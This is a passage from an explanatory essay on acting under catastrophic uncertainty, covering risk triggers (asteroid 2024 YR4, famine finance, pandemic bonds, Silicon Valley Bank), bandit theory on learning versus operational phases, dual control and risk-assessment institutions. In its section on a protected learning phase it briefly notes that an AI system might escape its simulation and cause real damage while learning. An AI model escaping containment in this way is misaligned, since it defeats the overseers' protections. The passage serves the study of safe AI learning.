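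Guillouet and Martimort's later work changes the explanation. In the February 2026 version of *Acting in the Darkness*, they find that a decision-maker who keeps track of both the stock and the evidence from past survival can follow the best plan throughout. The case for binding rules then depends on officials who don't keep track. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a series of officials who each take office with the same fixed belief and ignore the years that have passed without a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe was under way, ten quiet years should have lowered the estimate to about 8 per cent, but each new official would go back to 20 per cent.

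Pessimistic officials might be expected to be careful, but here they do too much. Someone who thinks the tipping point has already passed sees less reason to hold back, as in the fatalism described earlier. The best level for a rule to impose at the very start is

x = σ + (p − q) ÷ (1 − p) × G

The terms are:

- σ is the level of activity that officials would choose for themselves.
- p is the probability they give to the tipping point having already passed.
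- q is the probability that a well-informed planner would give.
- G is how quickly the "value of optimism" changes as the stock grows. This value is the difference between the future benefits officials expect and those they would get if the tipping point had in fact passed.

G is negative if the tipping point, assuming it is still ahead, is either close enough or far enough away. If G is −4, officials put the probability at 20 per cent and the planner puts it at 8 per cent, the rule should hold activity 0.6 units below the level officials would choose. If both start with the same probability, there is no reason under the formula for an initial cap, even though officials will later ignore the evidence from survival. If officials are more optimistic than the planner, the formula gives a minimum level of activity instead.

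A legislature therefore has to know whether its successors will be too cautious or not cautious enough, and it may not. In the 2024 version of *Acting in the Darkness*, by contrast, Guillouet and Martimort find that decision-makers who can't observe past actions are too cautious, and that this has only minor effects on welfare. The models give a possible reason for binding rules but not a general case for strict ones.

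The 2026 papers are more useful on institutions. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, or laws that require officials to learn from experience, reduce the need for blunt caps. They also assume that a constitution can't make its limits depend on how events unfold. A trigger is a simple way to make limits depend on events, so it can avoid some of the drawbacks of a fixed cap. If the body records why it chose the trigger, it also gives new officials information they might otherwise lack.

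### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts:

- **Indicator:** something that observers can measure while the response can still work, such as a river forecast or a count of infections.
- **Level:** the value of the indicator at which the response begins.
- **Response:** a specific action, such as opening shelters in named districts. A promise to "consider further measures" leaves the decision for later.
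- **Funding:** money already set aside. Without it, the trigger sets off only an appeal for money.
- **Person responsible:** someone with the authority to declare that the indicator has reached the level and to start the response.
- **Review date:** a time to compare the trigger with experience, preferably when no emergency is near.

The trigger level determines how many false alarms the body will accept to avoid missing a real event. Suppose disaster strikes in 10 of every 100 seasons, and the body can set its trigger low, medium or high. As before, a disaster costs 1,000 and a timely response averts 80 per cent of that. The last three columns show the total loss over 100 seasons, including the cost of all responses.

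| Level | Disasters detected | False alarms | Loss if a response costs 50 | Loss if it costs 200 | Loss if it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 27 | 4,600 | 10,000 | 17,200 |
| Medium | 7 of 10 | 9 | 5,200 | 7,600 | 10,800 |
| High | 4 of 10 | 1 | 7,050 | 7,800 | 8,800 |

The low level is best for the cheapest response, although three-quarters of its alarms are false. The high level is best for the most expensive response, although it misses most disasters. Moving from the medium level to the low one adds 20 alarms, of which two, or 10 per cent, are real. The move is worthwhile only if a response costs less than 80, the cost at which the action threshold is 10 per cent. A body should judge a lower level by the extra alarms it would cause rather than by the share of all alarms that are false.

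### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Planetary defence has a separate trigger for each of several responses. Two groups agreed on the criteria, which are set out in a United Nations paper. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) consists of organisations that detect and track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of space agencies that would advise on how to deflect one.

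| Response | Probability of hitting Earth | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns of the threat | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit stated |
| Governments plan preparations on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

Astronomers often know only how bright an asteroid is, and a small, pale one can look as bright as a large, dark one. The criteria therefore include an equivalent brightness for each size. Planning a mission requires a lower probability of impact than preparing on the ground. This makes sense because a spacecraft takes years to design, build and fly, and planning one on paper costs little. Local authorities can usually wait longer before they plan an evacuation.

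Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, in December 2024. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that its probability of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 reached 3.1 per cent, and that an impact could have devastated a city. According to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, the risk led the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first threat communication. The Global Challenges Foundation writes that the UN's space office notified every member state and informed the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group. Astronomers then tracked the asteroid with telescopes around the world, and in February 2025 they ruled out an impact with Earth.

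The probability rose before it fell because better measurements narrowed the range of possible paths, even though the orbit never changed. Suppose the asteroid might pass anywhere in a strip 100 times as wide as Earth, with Earth inside it and every position equally likely. The probability of impact is 1 per cent. If better measurements narrow the strip to 32 Earth widths and Earth is still inside, the probability rises to 3.1 per cent. If the next measurements leave Earth outside the strip, it drops to zero. A body that uses a 1 per cent trigger should expect nearly all its warnings to end with the probability dropping to zero. This is acceptable because the first response is mainly to inform governments and keep observing.

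The criteria worked well for 2024 YR4, but that case tested only the cheap early steps. The probability of impact never reached the 10 per cent threshold for preparations on the ground, and the danger passed before any government had to pay for a mission.

Astronomers also almost lost the ability to measure the indicator. By spring 2025 the asteroid had become too faint to see, and it still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. ESA reports that most people assumed nobody would see it again until 2028. If the possible impact had been with Earth, waiting until 2028 for new observations would have left only about four years for a mission.

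A team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect asteroid 2024 YR4. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the new measurement had an uncertainty of 50 milliarcseconds, compared with 700 for the earlier estimate of the asteroid's path. NASA (2026), which had put the chance of a lunar impact at 4.3 per cent, ruled it out and now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. The team also ruled out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

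*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) warns that some asteroids quickly move out of reach of ground-based telescopes, so a hazard assessment may depend on observations from space. Funding for a trigger should therefore cover measuring the indicator as well as responding to it.

### Famine, floods and pandemic bonds

Before Somalia's 2011 famine, donors had warnings but no agreed trigger for acting on them. Two monitoring services, the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a United Nations unit, warned donors repeatedly from the second half of 2010, as the rains failed and food prices rose. Large sums arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011. A later study, commissioned by the two services, estimated that about 258,000 people died, roughly half of them children under five.

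More forecasts would probably not have solved this problem. Rob Bailey of Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in *Managing Famine Risk* (2013) that donor governments saw more political risk than reward in early action. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the affected area, and officials feared that aid would reach the group. A declaration of famine made spending easier to defend, but it is a poor trigger for prevention because it requires evidence that many people are already malnourished and dying.

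Aid agencies have since developed forecast-based finance, in which a forecast releases money that donors have already set aside. In Bangladesh in 2020, the World Food Programme began preparing when a forecast up to ten days ahead gave more than a 50 per cent chance of a severe flood on the Jamuna river. A second forecast, about five days ahead, then triggered payments of about $53 to each household.

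*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received these payments with similar households that the programme had failed to reach. Those that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better and had lost fewer assets.

This is good evidence that the payments helped, though households weren't assigned at random, and those that weren't paid may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early, since the other households didn't get the same sum after the flood. But a false alarm would have done little harm, because poor families can use $53 even if no flood comes.

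The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a stricter trigger. In 2017 the bank sold bonds to investors, who received high interest and agreed to lose some or all of their money if a disease outbreak met certain conditions. The bank would then pass the money to poor countries. For a coronavirus, the conditions included:

- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- at least 250 deaths in eligible countries
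- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- a continuing rise in cases

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. The outbreak met the conditions for payment at the end of March, and the facility allocated about $196 million to 64 countries in late April, when the world had about three million confirmed cases. An earlier Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people, but the facility released none of the bond money because too few people died in a second country.

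Investors had reason to want such conditions, because they needed to estimate how often they would have to pay and didn't want to lose money over a small outbreak or a disputed count. But every additional requirement makes a trigger slower and more likely to miss a real threat. Suppose each of three independent indicators detects a real threat 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. A trigger that requires all three would detect only 51 per cent of real threats, with almost no false alarms. A trigger that requires only one would detect 99 per cent, but would give a false alarm 27 per cent of the time. The strict trigger might suit a large payment for reconstruction, but not money meant to contain an outbreak at the start.

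The conditions also relied on confirmed deaths. Deaths come weeks after infection, and countries with few tests undercount them. A fund for early containment could have released a small sum at early signs of spread and kept the stricter conditions for the rest of the money.

### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulators must act when a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, falls below set levels. Congress introduced this trigger in 1991, after a crisis among savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. In the early 1980s, when many associations were in danger of falling below their minimum capital requirement, their regulator lowered it twice. Many insolvent associations stayed open and ran up further losses.

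Under the 1991 rules, known as prompt corrective action, regulators must take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. They begin with measures such as limits on dividends and growth, and they must normally close a bank soon after its capital becomes critically low. The rules specify the indicator, the levels that trigger action and the responses, and give regulators less discretion to wait in the hope that a weak bank will recover.

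The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Bank Supervision* (2024) finds that the rules have repeatedly failed to prevent large losses because capital can lag behind other signs of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of the capital figures that regulators used. GAO notes that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in the same month, both had strong capital measures in 2022.

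Supervisors looked at more than capital. They had identified many concerns at the two banks since 2018, and they could see that Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown by 198 per cent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 per cent at 19 similar banks. But they had to decide for themselves when a concern justified an enforcement action. According to GAO, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until June 2022. It began work on an enforcement action that August but had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023. GAO estimated that the two failures might cost the deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion.

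The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough about those they found. Part of the reason was pressure on staff to meet a higher burden of proof, which led them to gather more evidence and delayed action, according to passages quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Michael Barr, who led the review, wanted supervisors to feel able to act despite uncertainty, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reports.

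According to its preface, the review was written with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. But supervisors had recorded many of the bank's problems before it failed, and the dates of the unfinished enforcement action don't depend on anyone's memory. The cultural explanation is less certain because it relies partly on what staff said afterwards, when they had a reason to blame the delay on pressure from above.

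GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving from a concern to an enforcement action. It recommended adding such criteria, and asked Congress to consider triggers based on signs such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. In 2011, it had recommended that regulators consider triggers other than capital. By February 2026 Congress had not acted, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures.

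GAO is right that capital is a late indicator, but its evidence doesn't show how well the alternatives would work. Comparing two failed banks with 19 others can show that the failed banks grew unusually fast, but not how many fast-growing banks survive, which a regulator would need to know to estimate the rate of false alarms. The Federal Reserve's observations on its oversight acknowledge that more forceful supervision may raise banks' costs or hinder lending. A growth trigger could begin with a mild response, such as an immediate inspection, and lead to restrictions only if the inspection finds a problem.

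In August 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised Signature Bank, changed its procedures to require examiners to consider stronger action if a bank leaves a problem uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. GAO calculated that this requirement would have applied to Signature Bank as early as 2019. But GAO doubted that the change would have been enough, because an examiner could consider stronger action and decide against it every time. The corporation told GAO that it intended to revise the requirement so that examiners would be expected to take stronger action.

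### Gaming, moving levels and unforeseen threats

Once money or penalties depend on an indicator, people have a reason to influence it. A government that fears embarrassment can keep out the survey teams whose data would confirm a famine. A bank can delay recognising a loss to keep its capital above a regulatory level, or grow just slowly enough to avoid an inspection. Independent measurement and a second indicator that is hard to manipulate at the same time as the first both help. But if the body requires both indicators to reach their trigger levels before it acts, anyone who wants to prevent the response has to suppress only one.

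A governing body can also defeat its own trigger by changing the level as the indicator approaches it, as the savings and loan regulator did. Any promise that a body can rewrite by itself carries this risk, including the if-then commitments that some AI companies have made. Sometimes the change is justified because new evidence shows that the old level was wrong. One test is whether the body would have made the same change if the indicator had been far from the level. Convenient changes would be harder to make if changes took effect only after several months and required published reasons and the approval of someone who won't bear the burden of responding. The body could still tighten the level immediately.

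Even a well-protected trigger covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. The asteroid criteria covered impacts on Earth, so they included no response to a 4.3 per cent chance of an impact on the Moon, although the debris might have endangered satellites. Prompt corrective action deals with banks that lose capital gradually, but Silicon Valley Bank lost about $42 billion in deposits in one day. Regulators had no trigger for such a fast run, and two days after the bank closed they used emergency powers to protect all its depositors.

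A trigger should set the latest point at which officials must act, and leave them free to act earlier or against a threat it doesn't cover. Otherwise, they may treat an indicator below the trigger level as proof of safety, or as an excuse to do nothing about a danger they can already see.

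## Separate learning and operational phases in theory

A trigger splits a programme into a period of watching and a response. Some governing bodies make a similar split from the start. They begin with a learning phase, mainly to reduce uncertainty that matters to a later decision, and then move to an operational phase, mainly to reduce the risk itself. Statisticians can calculate how much this separation worsens results in a simple model called the multi-armed bandit.

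The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, doesn't know which pays best on average, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing a poor machine wastes money, but a gambler who gives up on a machine too soon may miss the best one.

Doctors face the same problem when they treat patients while still learning which treatment works. Suppose a health agency has two treatments for a disease. Individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1 on a recovery scale, and one treatment is better by 0.5 on average, but the agency doesn't know which. It could use an explore-then-commit strategy, trying both treatments on an initial group and then using only the one that did better. Or it could use a fully sequential strategy, choosing each patient's treatment based on all the results so far.

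A common sequential rule starts with each treatment's average result and adds an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as more patients receive that treatment. The next patient gets whichever treatment has the higher total. A treatment can therefore be chosen either because it has done well or because few patients have had it.

Statisticians judge a strategy by its regret, the expected shortfall compared with using the best option every time. Here, each patient who gets the worse treatment adds 0.5 to the regret.

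### Why committing once doubles the regret

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, calculated the lowest regret that each kind of strategy can achieve with two options whose results follow bell curves. Over a long series of T choices, it is approximately

regret ≈ k × ln T ÷ Δ

where Δ is the gap between the two averages and k depends on the strategy:

| Strategy | k if the size of the gap is known | k if it is unknown |
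|---|---|---|
| Study for a fixed number of trials, then commit | 4 | No workable version |
| Study until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Keep learning throughout | 0.5 | 2 |

Even if the agency ends its study at the best moment, committing permanently doubles its regret compared with a sequential strategy, whether or not it knows the size of the gap. With 10,000 patients and an unknown gap, the formula gives a regret of about 74 for explore-then-commit and 37 for a sequential strategy. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the ratio is more reliable than the figures.

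The factor of two comes from how each strategy divides the patients. Before settling on a treatment, the agency has to rule out that the other is better. In a study phase that alternates between the treatments, it is equally unsure about both averages. Its data might make one treatment look 0.25 better than it is and the other 0.25 worse, and together these errors would be enough to hide which treatment is better.

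An agency that keeps learning gives most patients the treatment that looks better, so it soon knows that treatment's average almost exactly. It can then be wrong only about the other treatment, which would have to be 0.5 better than it looks, and one error that large is easier to rule out than two small ones.

The proof by Garivier and colleagues makes this precise. After n patients, the evidence against an error of size s has a strength of ns² ÷ 2. The total has to reach about ln T, which grows with T because a wrong choice would affect more patients. If n patients have received each treatment in a study phase, the condition is

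n(Δ/2)² ÷ 2 + n(Δ/2)² ÷ 2 ≥ ln T, so n ≥ 4 ln T ÷ Δ²

For a sequential strategy, n is the number of patients who have received the worse treatment, and the condition is

nΔ² ÷ 2 ≥ ln T, so n ≥ 2 ln T ÷ Δ²

With 10,000 patients, about 147 people get the worse treatment under explore-then-commit and 74 under the sequential strategy.

*Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agency can remove this penalty and still work in phases. The agency studies both treatments briefly, then spends a long time using the one that looks better, which gives it a precise estimate of that treatment's average. It then tests the rejected treatment again until it can tell the two apart, and commits for good. Over a long series, this does as well as the best sequential strategies. The doubled regret comes from never going back to the rejected option, and a single planned review can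 avoid it.

### Studies with a fixed length

Governments often decide how long a trial will last before it starts. Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev (2018), in *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation*, studied this kind of explore-then-commit strategy for a policy maker who assigns people to treatments as they arrive. The policy maker may care about more than the average result, such as inequality or poverty. Kock and colleagues judged each strategy by its worst case, the largest expected regret it could have under any pattern of results.

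Suppose the policy maker uses the first m of n people for the trial. If one treatment is much worse than the other, the trial itself causes a loss proportional to m. If the treatments differ only slightly, by about 1 ÷ √m, the trial can't reliably tell them apart. The policy maker may then choose the wrong one for everyone else, causing a loss of about n ÷ √m. A longer trial increases the first loss and reduces the second, and the two are about equal when m is about n^(2/3). Kock and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret of any explore-then-commit strategy of this kind grows at least as fast as n^(2/3).

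The worst-case regret of the best sequential strategies grows as n^(1/2), and no strategy can improve on that rate. For a million people, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and n^(1/2) is 1,000, ignoring constant multipliers.

The result is worse if nobody knows how many people will need treatment, because the policy maker then can't match the length of the trial to that number. After a trial of 1,000 people, for example, the chance of having chosen the wrong treatment stays the same however long the programme lasts. The worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of people treated, which is the fastest it can grow under any strategy.

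Kock and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 people, using a measure of welfare that takes account of inequality. Two sequential strategies had worst-case regret of 159 and 498, while four explore-then-commit strategies that ignored the total number of people had between 777 and 7,281. Even when Kock and colleagues chose the trial's length to suit the total number of people, an explore-then-commit strategy had about twice the regret of a sequential one for 1,000 people and three times as much for 60,000.

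These results are a stronger argument against fixing a study's length in advance than against separating the phases. In the explore-then-commit strategy of Garivier and colleagues, the results determine when the study ends. With two options and a known number of choices, the strategy's worst-case regret grows only as the square root of that number. The study ends early if one option is much worse. Kock and colleagues point out that their findings don't discredit randomised trials for other purposes, such as establishing whether a treatment has any effect.

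### Two measures of success

Cumulative regret counts every loss over a whole series. But the purpose of a learning phase may be to make a good choice at the end. For that purpose, the relevant measure is simple regret, the gap between the best option and the one the decision-maker finally recommends.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses two kinds of trial to explain the difference between cumulative and simple regret. In a trial for a severe disease, giving patients the wrong treatment harms them, so cumulative regret matters. A company that tests skin creams before selling one cares only about how good the chosen cream is, so it should minimise simple regret.

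These aims conflict. Suppose the health agency runs a trial with 100 patients and correctly suspects that one of two treatments is better. It can divide the patients evenly, or it can give 90 of them the treatment it suspects is better. Afterwards, it recommends whichever treatment had the higher average.

| Patients on the better and worse treatments | Chance of recommending the worse one | Simple regret | Cumulative regret |
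|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.6% | 0.003 | 25 |
| 90 and 10 | 6.7% | 0.033 | 5 |

The uneven trial has a fifth of the even trial's expected loss among the patients in it, but it is about eleven times as likely to end with the wrong recommendation, because ten patients provide little evidence about the worse treatment. The choice between the trials depends on how many people will receive the recommended treatment. With N later patients, the total expected loss is 25 + 0.003N for the even trial and 5 + 0.033N for the uneven one. The even trial is better if N is more than about 660.

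Bubeck and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict for three or more options with yes-or-no results. If a strategy keeps cumulative regret below a multiple of some function ε(n) after n trials, whatever the options are like, then in some cases its simple regret is at least

(Δ ÷ 2) × e^(−Dε(n))

where Δ is now the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the options. A smaller ε(n) keeps this minimum higher. The best strategies for cumulative regret have an ε(n) of ln n, so their simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n, and doubling the number of trials reduces that minimum only by a fixed factor. If the decision-maker divides the trials evenly, simple regret can fall exponentially, and doubling the trials roughly squares the small chance of a wrong choice.

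The proof relies on the possibility that the best option might fail every time anyone tries it, which is more likely when there are fewer trials. A decision-maker who wants to limit losses stops trying an option after a few failures, so after an unlucky start they may never learn that it was the best one.

This result applies to large numbers of trials. Bubeck and colleagues found that with a small or moderate number, a strategy designed for low cumulative regret can also make the better final choice, because it spends fewer trials on clearly bad options. So a governing body can have good reason to judge a learning phase by its final recommendation, but doing so doesn't always require studying every option equally.

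### When one error is fatal

Bandit theory usually assumes that every mistake is recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped this assumption because they were concerned with AI systems, such as surgical robots, that can do irreparable harm. They measure success by the probability of getting through the whole series of decisions without a catastrophe.

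This means a good strategy must keep the total risk of catastrophe small, not just the average risk per step. Suppose a strategy makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent, which would be excellent progress in an ordinary bandit problem. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 37 per cent to 0.004 per cent.

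Plaut and colleagues therefore let the learner ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. Even then, they found that in the worst case a learner must keep asking at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. In their proof, situations fall into many groups, and advice about one group doesn't help with another. A learner who asks only occasionally never gets advice about most of the groups, so it has to guess, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

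The learner can do much better under three conditions:

- The mentor is almost always safe.
- An action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.
- The mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods.

The learner can then act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, how often it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor's approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same approach to other learning methods, and considers total irreversible damage as well as the chance of a single catastrophe.

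The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. The limit that Plaut and colleagues prove on the extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a slowly growing factor, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features, halving the limit takes about two million times as many steps. A governing body facing a new global threat also has no mentor who has safely handled one before. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no safe mentor, but a governing body can't opt out of a natural threat.

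Ruin can also come from many small losses. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), a player starts with a budget and must stop when it runs out. The usual guarantees assume a fixed number of rounds, so they don't carry over directly, because how long the player lasts depends partly on the strategy. If no single option gives the player any chance of surviving indefinitely, switching between options doesn't either. A governing body in that position needs a new option more than better information about its existing ones.

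### Few trials, slow results and costly changes

The case against separate phases is also weaker when there are few decisions to make. Garivier and colleagues simulated two options with a gap of 0.2. The explore-then-commit strategy for an unknown gap did very well over short series of choices, and sequential strategies overtook it only after many more than 250 choices. A government that may face one pandemic in a generation will not make that many, so the factor of two is not a good reason for it to avoid separate phases.

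Separate phases are also useful when results arrive slowly. Jin and colleagues note that a trial would take far too long if doctors waited for each patient's outcome before treating the next. Doctors can instead treat patients in batches and reconsider after each batch. With two options, a version of the double explore-then-commit strategy needs only a fixed number of batches to match the best sequential strategies, however many patients there are. But if harm takes decades to appear, as it might after the Greenland ice sheet passes a tipping point, even two batches may take too long.

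If changing course is expensive, a body can also reconsider less often without losing much. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on switching costs, which found that the number of batches needed for the best worst-case rate grows only as ln(ln T), where T is the number of choices. Before a constant multiplier, this is about 2.6 for a million choices and 3 for a billion. A few scheduled reviews may therefore achieve most of what continuous adjustment would. The result doesn't help if the body can't change course at all, for instance after releasing an organism that can't be recalled.

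### A protected learning phase

The advantage of a separate learning phase is clearest when mistakes made during it do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, models such a phase. An AI system can choose catastrophic options while learning, because they are only simulated or because human overseers evaluate them before anyone carries them out. It must then settle on one option that almost always avoids catastrophe. The measure of success is simple regret, with a very large penalty for catastrophes.

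Rare catastrophes seldom appear in ordinary tests. If one situation in a million leads to disaster, testers who choose situations at random need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Taylor proposes testing the situations in which the learner suspects an option will fail. If one in a hundred of these leads to disaster, about 300 tests are enough. A protected phase is valuable partly because testers can look for failures on purpose, which would be reckless in normal operation.

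The method depends on strong assumptions. For every option, the learner's guess about where the dangers lie must contain a "grain of truth", which means it can't leave out any real danger or understate it by more than a known factor. At least one option must carry no risk of catastrophe, and the learner must know which situations it will face afterwards. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that these conditions seem hard to meet. If the danger comes from a mechanism nobody has thought of, the testers will look in the wrong places, as the ozone forecasters did.

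Mistakes in the learning phase are also acceptable only if the protection works. An AI system that can escape from its simulation can do real damage while it learns. Even if the system stays contained, the tests may not prepare it for everything it encounters later. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general AI system will inevitably encounter new situations after training, so they prefer to let it keep asking for help. A body that relies on a protected phase therefore needs evidence that the protection holds and that the tests resemble real conditions, as well as good test results.

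### Dual control

Engineers studied a related question about machines that must act while still learning. In papers published from 1960 onward, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control, because an action can both change a system and reveal how it works.

A controller can sometimes separate learning from acting without any loss. Suppose a reservoir operator wants to keep the water at a target level and has an imprecise gauge, but knows exactly how much water each gate setting releases. If the level changes in proportion to the water released, the errors follow a bell curve, and the harm is measured as the square of the distance from the target, the operator can estimate the level and then set the gates as if the estimate were exact. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. It works here because moving the gates doesn't affect how well the operator can estimate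 the level, and because being too high is as harmful as being equally far too low.

The condition about costs does not hold for catastrophes. Suppose the best estimate of the water level behind a dam is 9 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and the dam overflows above 10 metres. An operator who treats the estimate as exact sees no danger, although there is about a 2 per cent chance that the level is already too high. A separate team can still estimate the level, but it has to give the operator the whole range of possible levels, not just the most likely one.

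Separating estimation from action causes a greater loss if the operator doesn't know how much water a gate setting releases. The operator can learn this only by moving the gates. A small test opening may move the water off target today but make later control much better. An operator who considers only today's results will never try it, but one who plans ahead will choose openings partly to learn from them and will avoid large ones until their effects are clearer.

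Governing bodies face both situations. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit without launching a mission to deflect it, and volcanologists can monitor a volcano whether or not anyone has left its slopes. In such cases, the threat can be studied before anyone acts, as long as the study ends early enough for the response to work. It is often harder to learn about a remedy without using it. In 1976, American health officials could look for swine flu without vaccinating anyone, but they couldn't discover that way that the vaccine had a serious side effect, Guillain-Barré syndrome. The syndrome was so rare after vaccination that a trial with 5,000 volunteers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing even one case. Officials could measure the risk only by vaccinating very large numbers of people and recording what happened to them.

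## Separate phases and measures of success in institutions

The bandit results concern separation in time, where a body studies first and operates later. Institutions also separate roles, so that one group assesses a risk and another decides what to do about it. Either kind of separation can exist without the other. In Guadeloupe, scientists assessed the volcano during the same weeks that the prefect was deciding on the evacuation. In the models of koala and abalone protection, a single agency surveys for some years and then protects.

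A body separates its phases in time to avoid paying for a response before it knows whether it needs one, while it separates roles to stop people who want a particular decision from shaping the evidence for it.

### Assessors and decision-makers

The standard account of separate roles is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Congress ordered the study after American agencies struggled to defend the science behind their decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances. Reuel Stallones, who had sat on the CDC's vaccine committee in 1976, chaired the study.

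The Red Book distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Assessors ask whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to, then combine the answers into an estimate of the risk. Managers weigh that estimate alongside costs, law and politics, and choose what to do.

The Red Book's committee recommended no radical change in who performed assessments, although people often remember the report as a call for separate organisations. It found that the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving assessors to a separate organisation would not fix. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two kinds of judgement distinct and to adopt common guidelines for filling gaps in the data. For example, assessors have to decide whether to assume that a chemical that causes tumours in rats at high doses might also cause them in people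 at low doses. If an agency chooses that assumption in advance and applies it to every chemical, the assumption is harder to change to suit one case.

Warner North, another member of the committee, later described the elements of the Red Book as a bridge between science and policy, in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). The National Academies published the Red Book's successor, *Science and Decisions*, in 2009. A National Academies summary describes a risk assessment process that was by then bogged down by delays, disputes over credibility and a mismatch between the available data and what decision-makers needed to know.

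*Science and Decisions* asked agencies to design each assessment around the decisions it would inform. Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008) outlines the procedure. Managers and assessors first identify the possible responses and the analyses that could distinguish between them. The assessors then carry out the analyses and check whether they do so. Finally, the managers compare the benefits of each response and decide.

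This can change what assessors study. Suppose people worry about a contaminant in both food and water. The National Academies suggest that a simpler study of both may be better than an elaborate study of the water with a cursory look at the food. The simpler study could show a manager which source to clean up first.

Closer contact between the two groups carries a risk, because whoever lists the options can leave one out. David Sencer's four options for swine flu, for example, did not include storing the vaccine and waiting. An assessment designed around those four would have missed the most important alternative, even if the assessors were honest. The National Academy of Sciences committee asked in its 2009 report for questions broad enough to bring in the best available options. A governing body could go further and let outsiders add an option before the assessment starts.

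### What drug trials must show

Drug development is the most familiar example of separation in time. A company tests a new drug on people in phases, then regulators review the results and decide whether the company may sell it.

| Phase | Usual participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few dozen people, often healthy | What doses can people tolerate? |
| 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? |
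| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Do its benefits outweigh its harms? |
| 4 | Patients who take it after approval | Does it have rarer or slower effects? |

Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 trials reach the market. A phase 2 trial that ends the development of an ineffective drug is a success, because it spares thousands of people from taking part in a larger trial.

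Phase 4 exists because even a large trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a given side effect, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Guillain-Barré syndrome after the swine flu vaccine was far rarer than that. Some of the learning can begin only after approval, when the operational phase starts.

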